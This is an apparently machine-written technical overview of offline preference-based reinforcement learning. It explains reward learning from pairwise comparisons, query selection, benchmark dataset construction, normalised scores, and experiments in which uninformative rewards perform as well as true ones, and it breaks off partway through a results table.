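# Offline preference-based reinforcement learning: its benchmarks and the disagreement baseline for choosing questions

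## Learning a policy from recorded behaviour and pairwise choices

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning trains a controller, such as the software that drives a robot, from a fixed recording of past behaviour and a small number of answers to the question "which of these two clips is better?". The recording contains no scores, and the learner never acts in the environment during training. The method suits problems where trial and error would be dangerous or slow and where nobody knows how to write the goal as a formula.

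### Rewards, returns and segments

Take a simulated robot arm that has to push a block across a table to a marked spot. At each time step there is a *state* (the angles of the joints, the position and speed of the block) and the controller sends an *action* (a command to each motor). A *policy* is the rule that picks actions: π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. A *reward* is a number attached to each step, say minus the distance from the block to the spot. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later steps shrunk by a discount factor γ a little below 1. Reinforcement learning (RL) looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

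$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

A *trajectory* is the record of every state and action in one run. A *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory, often 25 to 50 steps. A person answering a question sees segments, such as the arm nudging the block for a second or two.

A reward equal to minus the block's distance from its target is easy to write, but it gives an arm that slams the block into place the same score as one that slides it there. Other tasks are harder to write any reward for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. A simpler reward often produces behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. Demonstrating the task doesn't solve the problem if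 the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's.

People can recognise good behaviour when they see it. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips because, in some domains, they found this easier than giving numerical scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning. Comparing clips took hardly longer than comparing single frames and helped learning much more. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to answer. Longer clips can provide more information per answer, though Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, note that the answers may get noisier.

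### From choices to rewards

A *reward model* is a neural network that assigns a reward to each state or state-action pair. To train it on comparisons, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. It makes the probability that a person prefers segment σ¹ to segment σ² depend on the summed rewards of each:

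$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Suppose the model's rewards sum to 3 over the first clip of the arm and to 2 over the second. The predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is then e³/(e³ + e²), or about 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4), which is 73%. This chance depends only on the gap between the sums. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

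If two segments have equal length, adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change the predicted choice between them. The answers therefore don't determine the reward's zero point, so Christiano and colleagues rescale the learned rewards to have zero mean and a fixed spread before using them.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over the set of answers D:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)\in D}\big[\,y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-y)\log\big(1-P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)\big)\big]$$

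Here y is 1 if the person chose the first segment, 0 if they chose the second and 0.5 for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so a surprising answer produces a larger update to the network's weights. The person never marks which moment made a clip better. The network has to learn this by fitting many comparisons at once, which is difficult with only a few dozen answers.

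Two papers question the assumption that people choose between clips by summed reward. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) consider a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Two clips that both miss the goal then have equal sums, even if one moves the block towards the spot and the other moves it away, and any person would prefer the first. Following earlier work, they argue that people judge *regret*, which is how far each action falls short of the best one available. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Zuo and colleagues (2023) add that a viewer may judge a clip by only one part of it. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they found that a reward model's output matched the true reward poorly. A poor match at each step need not ruin the policy, since quite different rewards can favour the same behaviour.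 Much of the worry about human choices disappears in experiments where a scripted teacher answers the questions, because the teacher is a program that chooses by comparing the segments' true summed rewards.

### The two-stage pipeline

Christiano and colleagues worked online: the policy kept acting, its latest behaviour supplied new clips, and people's answers kept updating the reward model. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, moved the procedure offline. Their observation was that a recorded dataset already contains segments worth asking about. One can replay them to a person without running the robot again and without building an accurate simulator. The workshop preprint called the method OPAL. The journal version, by Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, renamed it OPRL,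 and it runs as follows:

1. Choose a query. Draw many pairs of segments from the dataset, estimate how much an answer about each pair would help, and ask about the best pair. (One such estimate is how much an ensemble of reward models disagrees about the winner.)
2. Fit the reward model to all the answers so far, then go back to step 1 until the label budget, the permitted number of queries, runs out.
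3. Relabel the dataset: run the reward model over every recorded step and write its output where the missing reward should be.
4. Run an offline RL algorithm on the relabelled dataset to get a policy.

Relabelling lets a few answers set the reward for a large dataset. In one of the maze tasks in the 2023 paper, 15 answers set the reward on a million recorded steps. Mistakes in the reward model spread just as widely, and Hejna and Sadigh describe them passing into the value estimates and then into the policy.

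Offline learning also gives up a safeguard. In the online experiments, fresh comparisons stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward, because people saw the resulting behaviour and marked it down. Offline, people can compare only clips that already exist. But offline learning is safer and can reuse data recorded for some other purpose. Shin and colleagues had a dataset of a simulated ball moving between random points in an open area, with no complete laps. One author answered queries with counter-clockwise laps in mind, and the resulting policy joined pieces of the recorded paths into continuous circling.

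*Optimal Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of paper in this area. Some start from a fixed set of answered comparisons. Others, such as those on OPRL, start with no answers and query a teacher during training. The choice of questions matters only in the second kind.

### Why offline RL stays close to the data

Most RL algorithms estimate a *Q-function*: Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Standard Q-learning trains Q(s, a) towards the target

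$$r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where s′ is the next state. The maximum runs over all actions, including ones that appear nowhere in the recording, and this is where the trouble starts.

Suppose every trajectory of the arm shows gentle pushes. The Q-network still estimates a value for a violent swipe, but with no data behind it the estimate is a guess. Some such guesses are too high, and because the update takes the maximum over actions, it selects those and copies their error into the values of earlier states. An online learner would try the swipe, the block would fly off the table, and the estimate would drop. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline training has no such correction. Offline RL algorithms are therefore designed to be pessimistic, meaning that they favour policies whose behaviour the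 dataset covers. Three of these algorithms matter here.

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (AWR; Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) learns a policy using two ordinary regressions. One fits a value V(s), the average return from each state s. The other trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(A/β). The *advantage* A is the return that followed the action minus V(s), and β controls how much the weights differ.

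In CQL, Kumar and colleagues keep the Q-learning update and add a penalty that lowers the estimated values of actions the current policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. With a large enough penalty, the estimated value of the policy is a lower bound on its true value, so the policy no longer benefits from overestimates of unseen actions.

**IQL**, from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), never evaluates an unseen action. It fits V(s) with a lopsided squared error, which moves V(s) towards the value of the best recorded actions. At a typical setting, recorded actions that beat the estimate count nine times as much as those that fall short. IQL then trains a policy using AWR's weighted copying.

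The learned policy reflects both the rewards and the recorded behaviour. If the recorded behaviour is good, the policy can be good for that reason alone, which makes it harder to judge a reward model by the policy trained with it.

### Methods without a reward model

Some methods drop the separate reward model. Inverse preference learning (IPL), from Hejna and Sadigh, computes the reward from the Q-function. For a fixed policy, the reward is Q(s, a) minus the discounted value of the next state. IPL puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the Q-function directly on the answers. Contrastive preference learning (CPL), from Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, models the choices with regret instead of reward. Under its assumptions, an action's advantage is proportional to the log of its probability under the best policy, so CPL scores a segment by the log-probabilities of its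 actions and trains the policy by supervised learning, with no RL step.

Direct preference-based policy optimization (DPPO), from An and colleagues, trains a network to predict which of two segments a person would choose and uses it to label more pairs from the recording. DPPO then moves the policy's actions closer to those in the preferred segment than to those in the rejected one. Perhaps the crudest alternative, from Xu and colleagues, keeps the RL step and assigns a reward of +1 to every timestep of a chosen segment and −1 to every timestep of a rejected one.

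The two-stage pipeline is still the norm. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe it as typical of existing offline methods, though they propose a replacement. The usual disagreement rule compares the predictions of several reward models, so it belongs with this pipeline.

### The normalised score

Returns on different tasks come in different units, so papers rescale them. The common formula comes from Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, a widely used collection of offline datasets with simulators for testing the resulting policies:

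$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{return of a random policy}}{\text{return of an expert policy} - \text{return of a random policy}}$$

The meaning of "expert" depends on the task. For the simulated walking and running robots, it is an agent trained by online RL. For the two-dimensional mazes, it is the hand-designed controller that collected the data. For the AntMaze and kitchen tasks, the upper reference is an estimate of the highest possible score.

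Shin and colleagues also put a random policy at 0, but they set 100 at the performance of the policy that the same offline RL algorithm learns from the true rewards. A score of 100 means that training on the learned reward produced as good a policy as training on the true one. The robot may still do the task badly at that score, and scores can exceed 100.

The difference between the two scales can be large. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists D4RL reference returns of −280.18 and 12,135 for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. On one HalfCheetah dataset, Shin and colleagues' AWR policy trained on true rewards had a return of about 4,138, which is 100 on their scale and about 36 on D4RL's. On another, recorded from a random policy, training on true rewards raised the return only from −286 to 11. Going by those returns, a ten-point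 lead on their scale for that dataset is about 30 units of return, or a quarter of a point on D4RL's.

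## How the benchmark datasets are built and scored

A benchmark for offline preference-based RL consists of a pool of recorded behaviour without rewards, a source of answers to preference questions, a label budget, and a final evaluation of the policy. For the evaluation, researchers run the finished policy in the simulator used to record the behaviour and add up the true reward it earns, or count how often the robot completes the task.

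The true reward still affects the experiment after it is deleted from the dataset. A scripted teacher uses it to answer the questions, and the evaluation uses it again. Often the agents that produced the recorded behaviour were also trained on it. The methods below for building datasets differ mainly in how much of the wanted behaviour the dataset already contains. A policy can score well by copying if there is plenty, but even a perfect reward model may not help if there is almost none.

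### D4RL with the rewards deleted

The cheapest recipe is to take an existing offline RL dataset and ignore its rewards. The usual choice is D4RL, from Fu and colleagues. Its best-known part covers three simulated robots that move in a vertical plane and have to travel forward: HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, and Walker2d, which has two legs. Fu and colleagues trained agents for these robots with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online RL algorithm, and recorded them at different stages:

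- *random*: steps from an untrained policy.
- *medium*: steps from an agent whose training stopped early.
- *medium-replay*: everything the agent did on its way to the medium level. This is its replay buffer, the store of past experience that SAC learns from.
- *medium-expert*: medium and expert data in equal parts.
- *expert*: steps from a fully trained agent.

These differences affect the questions one can ask. All the segments in a medium dataset come from one policy, so two of them may look much the same. A replay buffer also contains segments from early in training, when the policy was still poor, so a comparison can distinguish running from falling over.

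The navigation datasets are Maze2D and AntMaze. In Maze2D, a controller pushes a ball around a flat maze, and the state is the ball's position and velocity (four numbers). The recording is one unbroken run in which the ball heads for one random target after another, but the test is to reach a single fixed target, and the true reward depends on the distance to it. AntMaze replaces the ball with a four-legged robot that has to walk as well as navigate, and the true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The maze comes in three sizes (umaze, medium and large). The robot travelled between hand-picked places in the "play" versions and between random places in the "diverse" versions.

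Franka Kitchen uses recordings of people operating a simulated robot arm in a kitchen with a microwave, a kettle, a light switch and cabinets. The policy is tested on bringing several of these objects into a target arrangement. Every demonstration in the "complete" dataset shows the whole task. Only some do in "partial", and none do in "mixed", so a policy trained on "mixed" has to combine pieces of different demonstrations.

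Shin and colleagues ran their method on datasets from all these families except Walker2d and AntMaze, and on a simulation of traffic merging onto a highway. For their main comparison they kept five datasets on which uninformative rewards produced a clearly worse policy than the true rewards did: two sizes of Maze2D, HalfCheetah-random, the complete kitchen data and the traffic task.

They asked their questions in rounds. In the mazes, they trained the reward models on 5 random pairs, then added one pair per round. On HalfCheetah, whose state has 17 numbers, they started with 50 pairs and added 10 per round. The main results use 10 answers in the smaller maze (5 rounds), 15 in the larger (10 rounds) and 200 on HalfCheetah (15 rounds). The learning curves run for 10 rounds on all three, which makes 15, 15 and 150 answers. The finding that 15 answers nearly match the true rewards in the smaller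 maze therefore comes from the learning curve, while the main table reports the score after 10 answers.

### Tasks that the recording doesn't show

A drawback of D4RL's own tasks for this purpose is that in much of the data the robot is already doing what the test rewards, at some level of skill. Shin and colleagues therefore chose new goals for recordings made for a different task or for no particular task.

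The recording behind the counter-clockwise laps described earlier shows a ball travelling among the points of a 5-by-3 grid. From it they also taught clockwise laps, a path shaped like a digital 2, a path shaped like a Z, and a preference for staying near the top. The state includes velocity, so a reward model can give a high reward to moving left along the top edge and a low one to moving right. (A reward based on position alone couldn't tell a clockwise lap from a counter-clockwise one.)

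Another task puts a forbidden region in the middle of the medium-sized maze. The ball still has to reach the target, but the supervisor wants it to go around the region. After 25 questions chosen by disagreement, the policy took the longer route. The learner needs to know more than where the goal is, because the short and long routes both end there.

Shin and colleagues present the maze behaviours as drawings of the learned paths, without counting how often the ball cut a corner or entered the forbidden region. They give numbers for CartPole, in which a cart moves along a track with a pole hinged to it. An episode normally ends when the pole tips too far or the cart leaves the track. Shin and colleagues removed those endings so that the pole could swing full circle, and recorded 1,000 trajectories of 200 steps each from a random controller. They then used preferences to teach three behaviours: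 balancing the pole, spinning it quickly clockwise, and spinning it quickly counterclockwise.

| Behaviour | Average steps out of 200, random recording | Average steps out of 200, learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23.1 | 111.4 |
| Spinning clockwise | 71.4 | 128.2 |
| Spinning counter-clockwise | 72.1 | 190.4 |

A step counts as balancing if the pole is within 24 degrees of upright and the cart is in view. By this measure, the learned policy balances for nearly five times as many steps as the random controller. The policy is still far from mastering the task, since a good controller can keep the pole up for all 200 steps in ordinary CartPole.

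The spinning measure is looser. A step counts if the cart is in view and the pole is turning in the right direction, however slowly. A pole that rocked back and forth would get credit for about half its steps in either direction, which is probably why the random recording scores above 70. The counter-clockwise result is still convincing, because the pole turned the right way in 190 of 200 steps and so could have rocked very little.

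These tasks are good evidence that preferences can be used to learn a new behaviour from old data, but much weaker evidence about how to choose the questions. The learned policy is compared only with the recording, not with a policy trained on random questions or on a true reward for the new task. The results in the table could therefore have come from a rule that halved the number of answers needed or from one that didn't reduce it at all.

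### Replay buffers and noisy experts

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called LiRE. It also introduced new datasets, because policies can do well on D4RL with the wrong rewards. Other papers have since reused some of the paper's data. Most of the tasks come from Meta-World, which has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a box, pulling a lever or pressing a button. A few come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies with tasks such as walking and hopping.

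Their main recipe, also called medium-replay, covers eight Meta-World tasks:

1. Train three SAC agents on the task, using the true reward and a different random seed for each.
2. Measure the agents' success rate every 50,000 steps.
3. Stop when the average is near 50%, and keep the replay buffers as the pool.

Since 50,000 steps is a long gap, the success rate when training stops varies a lot. It averaged 32% on sweep, 36% on button-press-topdown-wall, 46% on box-close, 61% on drawer-open and 78% on lever-pull. Two datasets with the same label can therefore contain quite different amounts of competent behaviour. The share of successful attempts in a pool should also be lower than the success rate when training stopped, since the buffer includes the failures from early in training.

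They used the same procedure for three Control Suite tasks (hopper-hop, walker-walk and humanoid-walk), and stopped when the return was about halfway to its final level.

Choi and colleagues also made medium-expert datasets for three Meta-World tasks: box-close, sweep and hammer. Each combines 600 trajectories:

- 50 from an expert policy on the task itself.
- 50 from the expert with the object and the goal in different positions.
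- 100 from an expert on some other Meta-World task.
- 200 from a random policy.
- 200 from a policy that at each step takes the expert's action half the time and a random one otherwise.

They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to all of these policies. Meta-World's motor commands run from −1 to 1, so noise of that size often outweighs the intended action, and the label "expert" overstates the quality of the result. The 100 trajectories from another task are a useful addition because they show an arm moving purposefully towards the wrong goal, and a learner that copies purposeful movement will copy them too.

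To score a policy, Choi and colleagues trained it with IQL for 250,000 updates and tested it on 50 episodes every 5,000 updates. They report the average of the last five tests, over six random seeds. Averaging is better than picking the best test, because only someone with access to the true reward could know which test was best. They note that LiRE's best policy on sweep was competitive although its average was low, but a user could not identify that policy.

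Their metric on Meta-World is the success rate, with no rescaling, so the same figure can mean different things on different tasks. With the true rewards, IQL succeeded in 100% of episodes on drawer-open but only 56% on button-press-topdown-wall. A success rate of 50% would therefore be poor on the first task and close to the true-reward result on the second. IQL can also do better with learned rewards than with the true ones. It succeeded in 79% of episodes on button-press-topdown-wall with rewards that LiRE learned from 500 answers.

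### Mostly random data with a few good trajectories

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a much weaker pool of trajectories for 24 Meta-World tasks. Each dataset has 1,000 trajectories. Of these, 50 came from a scripted controller, a program written by hand to do the task, with some noise added to its actions. The other 950 came from a variant of this noisy controller that takes a random action with probability 0.8 at every step.

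About 24% of all actions follow the script (5% from the good trajectories, plus a fifth of the remaining 95%). But scripted actions scattered among random ones rarely complete the task. Sustained attempts occur mainly in the 50 good trajectories.

The label budget is ten answers, so the mixture matters. Ten random pairs contain 20 segments. If all trajectories are equally long, the chance that none of the 20 comes from the noisy expert is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In those runs, a learner that asks random questions may still learn something from the other segments, because some get closer to success than others. But a rule that can find the rare good segments can help more here than in a replay buffer where competent behaviour is common.

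For AntMaze, Yang, Hu and colleagues took six standard D4RL datasets and removed the rewards. The budget was again ten answers.

They use D4RL's normalised score throughout. D4RL has no Meta-World tasks, though, and their account of the experiments doesn't give the returns that correspond to 0 and 100 on those tasks. Their method scores 102 on push-wall, so 100 can't be the best possible return. The score also doesn't measure success, because Meta-World rewards partial progress, such as moving the gripper towards an object, and an arm can collect much of that reward without finishing the task.

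The Sweep scores for LiRE and OPRIDE can't be compared. LiRE's 77.5, with 500 answers, is a success rate on replay-buffer data, while OPRIDE's 78.5, with ten answers, is a rescaled return on mostly random data. The similar scores therefore don't show that OPRIDE matches LiRE with a fiftieth of the answers.

### Recordings made without a task

Producing the good behaviour in all the Meta-World datasets required the true reward or a working controller. Someone who turns to preferences because the goal is hard to write down would probably have neither. In their 2026 paper on reward-free representations, Yang, Hsu and colleagues used data that avoids this problem.

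Their pool comes from ExORL, a collection of recordings of agents that explored without any task. The agents in this pool used random network distillation, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. One network is trained to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. The prediction error is large in states unlike those the first network was trained on, and the agent receives this error as its reward. The recordings cover many states but rarely show an agent doing anything well or for long.

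Yang, Hsu and colleagues tested 16 tasks from the Control Suite, four for each of four bodies. The tasks for the two-legged Walker, for instance, are to walk, stand, run and flip. Because the explorers had no goal, the same kind of recording can be used for all four tasks, and the answers to the preference questions have to show which task is wanted. The metric is the return over an episode, which can reach 1,000 in the Control Suite.

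Exploration can leave gaps in the recorded data that better questions can't fill. In four of the tasks, a point must reach a particular corner of a maze. With 2,000 answers, the researchers' own method had an average return of 927 for the top-left corner and 6 for the bottom-right. They attribute the difference mainly to uneven coverage in the recording, along with the limited information in short segments. Their other experiments support the first explanation. In these, five methods received true rewards for 10,000 recorded steps and no preferences. All five had a return of at least 489 for the top-left corner, and none got above 236 for the bottom-right.

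The question set has two versions, each with 2,000 pairs. In the first, the pairs can come from anywhere in the recording, and methods may choose their own questions. In the second, all the pairs come from just 400 segments of 25 steps each, or 10,000 steps in total, so each segment appears in ten comparisons on average. The second version allows a comparison with methods that are given 10,000 true rewards, but 2,000 answers covering 400 segments carry different information from 2,000 answers covering 4,000 segments.

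### Tuning against the true reward

An offline method has many settings, such as the number of reward models, the length of training and the strength of pessimism. A researcher with a simulator can try several values and keep the one whose policy earns the highest true return. A user without a simulator can't do this, so a published score may be higher than the method would achieve in practice.

OPRIDE is the clearest example. It lowers the discount factor on the steps where its value estimates disagree most, so someone has to choose the lowered factor and the share of steps it applies to. Yang, Hu and colleagues tried six factors and five shares on four Meta-World tasks. The settings used in the main experiments, 0.7 and 30%, scored highest on all four. On bin-picking, scores ranged from 71 to 93 across the six factors, and the full results also report 93. They don't say that they used these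 scores to choose the settings, and they may have tried the alternatives afterwards. Either way, someone who had guessed 0.9 would have scored 75. They kept the competing methods' original settings, which were developed on other data and sometimes for far more than ten answers.

Yang, Hsu and colleagues report making a similar choice. Their method has a weight that controls how strongly the preferences change what it learned from the recording. They set it to 100 in all experiments because that value gave the strongest and most stable performance, as measured by true return.

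Choi and colleagues had less opportunity to fit the policy learner to their tasks, because they took IQL's settings from a public code library, which used them for D4RL's locomotion tasks. By default, they trained the reward model for 300 passes over the answers. When they tried 5,000, the success rate of an ordinary reward model trained on 500 random pairs rose from 10% to 33% on button-press-topdown, and from 10% to 32% on box-close. Changing this one setting more than tripled the baseline's score on both tasks, a larger gain than many papers report for a new method. LiRE still scored higher on both.

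Shin and colleagues chose the ensemble size to balance speed against the accuracy of the disagreement estimate. They set the length of AWR training so that the policy converged in time, and for CQL they used the values its creators recommend. These choices are mild, but they also made AWR their main algorithm because it worked across the tasks, which they could only know from the true returns. The number of training passes suits 10 questions per round, which they suggest is why asking 20 didn't help.

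Without the true reward, a user could hold back some of the answers and check how often the reward model predicts them. This would help decide how long to train the reward model, but it doesn't directly measure the policy's performance. It also leaves fewer answers for training, which is a problem when there are only ten. The fairest arrangement would be to fix all settings on one group of tasks and report results on another, but none of these four papers describes doing that.

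### Segments and budgets side by side

The budgets range from ten to 2,000 answers. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues reported, ten answers take less than a minute, 500 take 25 to 42 minutes, and 2,000 take 100 to 167 minutes. A question-selection rule that halves the budget saves the person answering 15 to 25 seconds on the smallest budget and 50 to 83 minutes on the largest.

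Segment length changes how many steps each answer covers. A teacher sees 1,000 steps in ten comparisons of two 50-step segments, and 25,000 steps in 500 comparisons of two 25-step segments. Shin and colleagues don't state their segment length, so it is hard to say how much their 10 or 15 answers in the mazes covered.

Budgets are also reported inconsistently across papers. Choi and colleagues describe the earlier experiments as using 100 answers or fewer, although the HalfCheetah schedule comes to 200. Yang, Hu and colleagues write that the disagreement baseline received one random question followed by three rounds of one question each, "making a total of 10 queries", but those questions add up to four. This may be an error in the description, but if the baseline had four answers and OPRIDE had ten, the comparison would be badly unfair.

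| Tasks | Source of the behaviour | Segment length (steps) | Label budget | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, two sizes (Shin and colleagues) | D4RL: one long run between random targets | Not stated | 10 and 15 | Return, with the true-reward policy at 100 |
| HalfCheetah-random (the same) | D4RL: a million steps from a random policy | Not stated | 200 | Return, with the true-reward policy at 100 |
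| Laps, shapes and forbidden region (the same) | D4RL: runs between random targets | Not stated | 25 chosen questions for the forbidden region; not stated for the rest | Drawings of the paths |
| CartPole, three behaviours (the same) | 1,000 random trajectories of 200 steps | Not stated | Not stated | Steps spent on the behaviour |
| Meta-World medium-replay, eight tasks (Choi and colleagues) | Replay buffers of three SAC agents | 25 | 500 and 1,000 | Success rate |
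| Meta-World medium-expert, three tasks (the same) | 600 trajectories, from noisy expert to random | 25 | 500 and 1,000 | Success rate |
| Control Suite, three tasks (the same) | Replay buffers of SAC agents | 25 | 500 | Return |
| Meta-World, 24 tasks (Yang, Hu and colleagues) | 50 noisy scripted trajectories and 950 mostly random ones | 50 | 10 | Normalised return |
| AntMaze, six datasets (the same) | D4RL | 50 | 10 | Normalised return |
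| Control Suite, 16 tasks (Yang, Hsu and colleagues) | ExORL: exploration without a task | 25 in the 400-segment version | 2,000 | Return |

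## Testing whether the reward matters at all

All of these benchmarks score the finished policy, and researchers then use the score to judge the learned reward. On much of D4RL that inference is weak, for the following reason:

1. A benchmark can rank reward-learning methods only if bad rewards lead to bad policies.
2. On many D4RL datasets, offline RL learns about as good a policy from rewards that contain no information about the task as it does from the true rewards.
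3. So a high score on those datasets is weak evidence that the learned reward is good.

The first premise is hard to dispute. If a policy trained with every reward set to zero scores 97 and one trained on the true rewards scores 100, a score of 98 doesn't show whether a method has learned the task. The second premise is empirical, and Shin and colleagues tested it before comparing ways of choosing questions.

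### Training without the reward

The test covers 17 D4RL datasets, with three policies trained on each: one with the true rewards, one with zero reward at every step, and one with the dataset's average reward at every step. Both replacements give good and bad recorded steps the same reward. The main results use AWR. An appendix repeats the test with CQL and with two older algorithms, BCQ and BEAR, which also keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Each result averages three random seeds.

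To summarise the results, they compute a degradation percentage:

$$100 \times \frac{\max\big(\text{true} - \max(\text{average}, \text{zero}, \text{random}),\ 0\big)}{\text{true} - \min(\text{average}, \text{zero}, \text{random})}$$

Here "true", "average" and "zero" are the returns of the three trained policies, and "random" is the return of a random policy. The formula divides the gap between the true-reward policy's return and the best of the other three by the gap between the true-reward policy's return and the worst of them. A dataset passes if the result is over 20%.

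| Dataset | True | Average | Zero | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 59.3 / 296.8 = 20.0% |
| maze2d-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 89.8 / 104.1 = 86.3% |
| hopper-medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |

In the maze, both policies trained without the true reward do worse than acting at random. On hopper-medium, the constant reward gives a slightly better policy than the true reward, so the degradation is zero.

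Shin and colleagues based their main comparison on the five datasets that passed. The two mazes scored 87.3% and 86.3%, the merging traffic dataset 57.7%, the complete kitchen dataset 25.0%, and halfcheetah-random 20.0%. The other twelve scored between 0 and 16.7%.

Halfcheetah-random is a marginal case. The returns in the table give 19.98%, but they are rounded, so the exact figure could be above or below the threshold. In the 2021 workshop version, Shin and colleagues divided by the size of the true-reward return instead and set the threshold at 25%. By that formula, halfcheetah-random scored 539.1% because its true-reward return, 11, is close to zero. The journal version fixed the formula and lowered the threshold, and the same five datasets passed. Under the new formula and the old threshold, halfcheetah-random would have failed.

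Shin and colleagues report results on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the true-reward policy scores 100. On halfcheetah-random, the zero-reward policy scores 80, so a learned reward that scores 85 there adds very little. On the smaller maze, the better of the two uninformative rewards scores only 13, and on the larger maze both score below 0, so a learned reward that scores 85 in either maze adds much more.

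### Why zeros turn AWR into copying

AWR makes it easy to see what happens when the reward disappears. It trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\Big)\log \pi(a \mid s)\Big]$$

where R(s, a) is the return that followed action a in the recording and V(s) is the fitted average return from state s. If every reward is zero, every return is zero, so V(s) is fitted to zero as well. The exponent is then 0 and every weight is exp(0) = 1, which leaves

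$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

With zero rewards, AWR has the same objective as behavioural cloning. It copies all recorded actions equally, good or bad, so its score depends on how good the recorded behaviour is. On halfcheetah-medium, copying gives a return of 3,898, against 4,096 with the true rewards. In the mazes, the recorded trips go to random targets, so a policy that copies them wanders around.

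Shin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to expert data, where a policy can reach expert performance without a reward by copying the expert. The BEAR results on halfcheetah-expert fit this explanation well. The returns were 11,329 with the true rewards and 11,269 with the average reward, both close to D4RL's expert reference of 12,135.

AWR's degradation on that dataset was similar, at 0%, but its returns were only 468 and 511, or about 6 points on D4RL's scale. AWR did badly with every reward, including the true one. A degradation of zero can therefore mean either that a useless reward is good enough or that the algorithm couldn't learn the task from any reward. In both cases the combination of dataset and algorithm can't be used to rank reward models, but only the first case supports the claim that expert data makes the reward unnecessary.

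### What a constant reward gives away

A constant reward behaves just like zero reward if all recorded runs from a given state last equally long, because their returns are then equal and every advantage is zero. If some runs end early, the returns differ and the constant reward no longer behaves like zero.

Suppose the reward is 1 at every step, β is 10, and we ignore discounting. In one Hopper state, the dataset contains two actions equally often. After the first, the robot falls 10 steps later, which ends the run. After the second, it stays up for 30 steps. The average return V(s) is 20, so the advantages are −10 and +10, and the weights are exp(−1) = 0.37 and exp(1) = 2.72. AWR gives the second action about seven times the weight of the first, so it learns to stay upright even though the reward is the same everywhere. If the reward were −1 at every step, the weights would swap, and AWR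 would learn to fall over.

On the five Hopper datasets, the average reward is positive because the true reward includes a bonus for every step the robot stays up, and the constant reward beat zero reward on all five. The relative gap was largest on hopper-random, where the constant gave a return of 129.8, zero gave 29.1 and the true rewards gave 123.3. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so a constant reward cannot favor longer episodes, and it beat zero on only three of five datasets. With three seeds per result, I would put little weight on any one of these differences, but the pattern matches the derivation.

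The leak matters especially for preference learning, because answers about segments of equal length can't determine a constant added to every step's reward. On Hopper, that constant alone can determine whether the robot stands or falls. Two reward models that give the same answer to every question can therefore produce different policies, and part of a Hopper score may come from how the researchers shifted the learned rewards before training.

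### Wrong rewards that beat copying

Copying can explain a policy that is about as good as the data. It can't explain one that is much better. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found many such policies. They replaced the true rewards in three ways:

- *Zero*: every step gets 0.
- *Random*: every step gets a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
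- *Negated*: every step gets minus its true reward, so the rewards favour the opposite of the task.

They tested five algorithms: IQL, CQL, the decision transformer (a sequence model that outputs actions meant to reach a chosen return), and ATAC and PSPI, two algorithms with proofs that they are pessimistic. The datasets were 15 from D4RL, covering Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 15 from Meta-World. The whole study took about 16,000 training runs. These are ATAC's scores on three of the Hopper datasets, on D4RL's scale:

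| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Behavioural cloning | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
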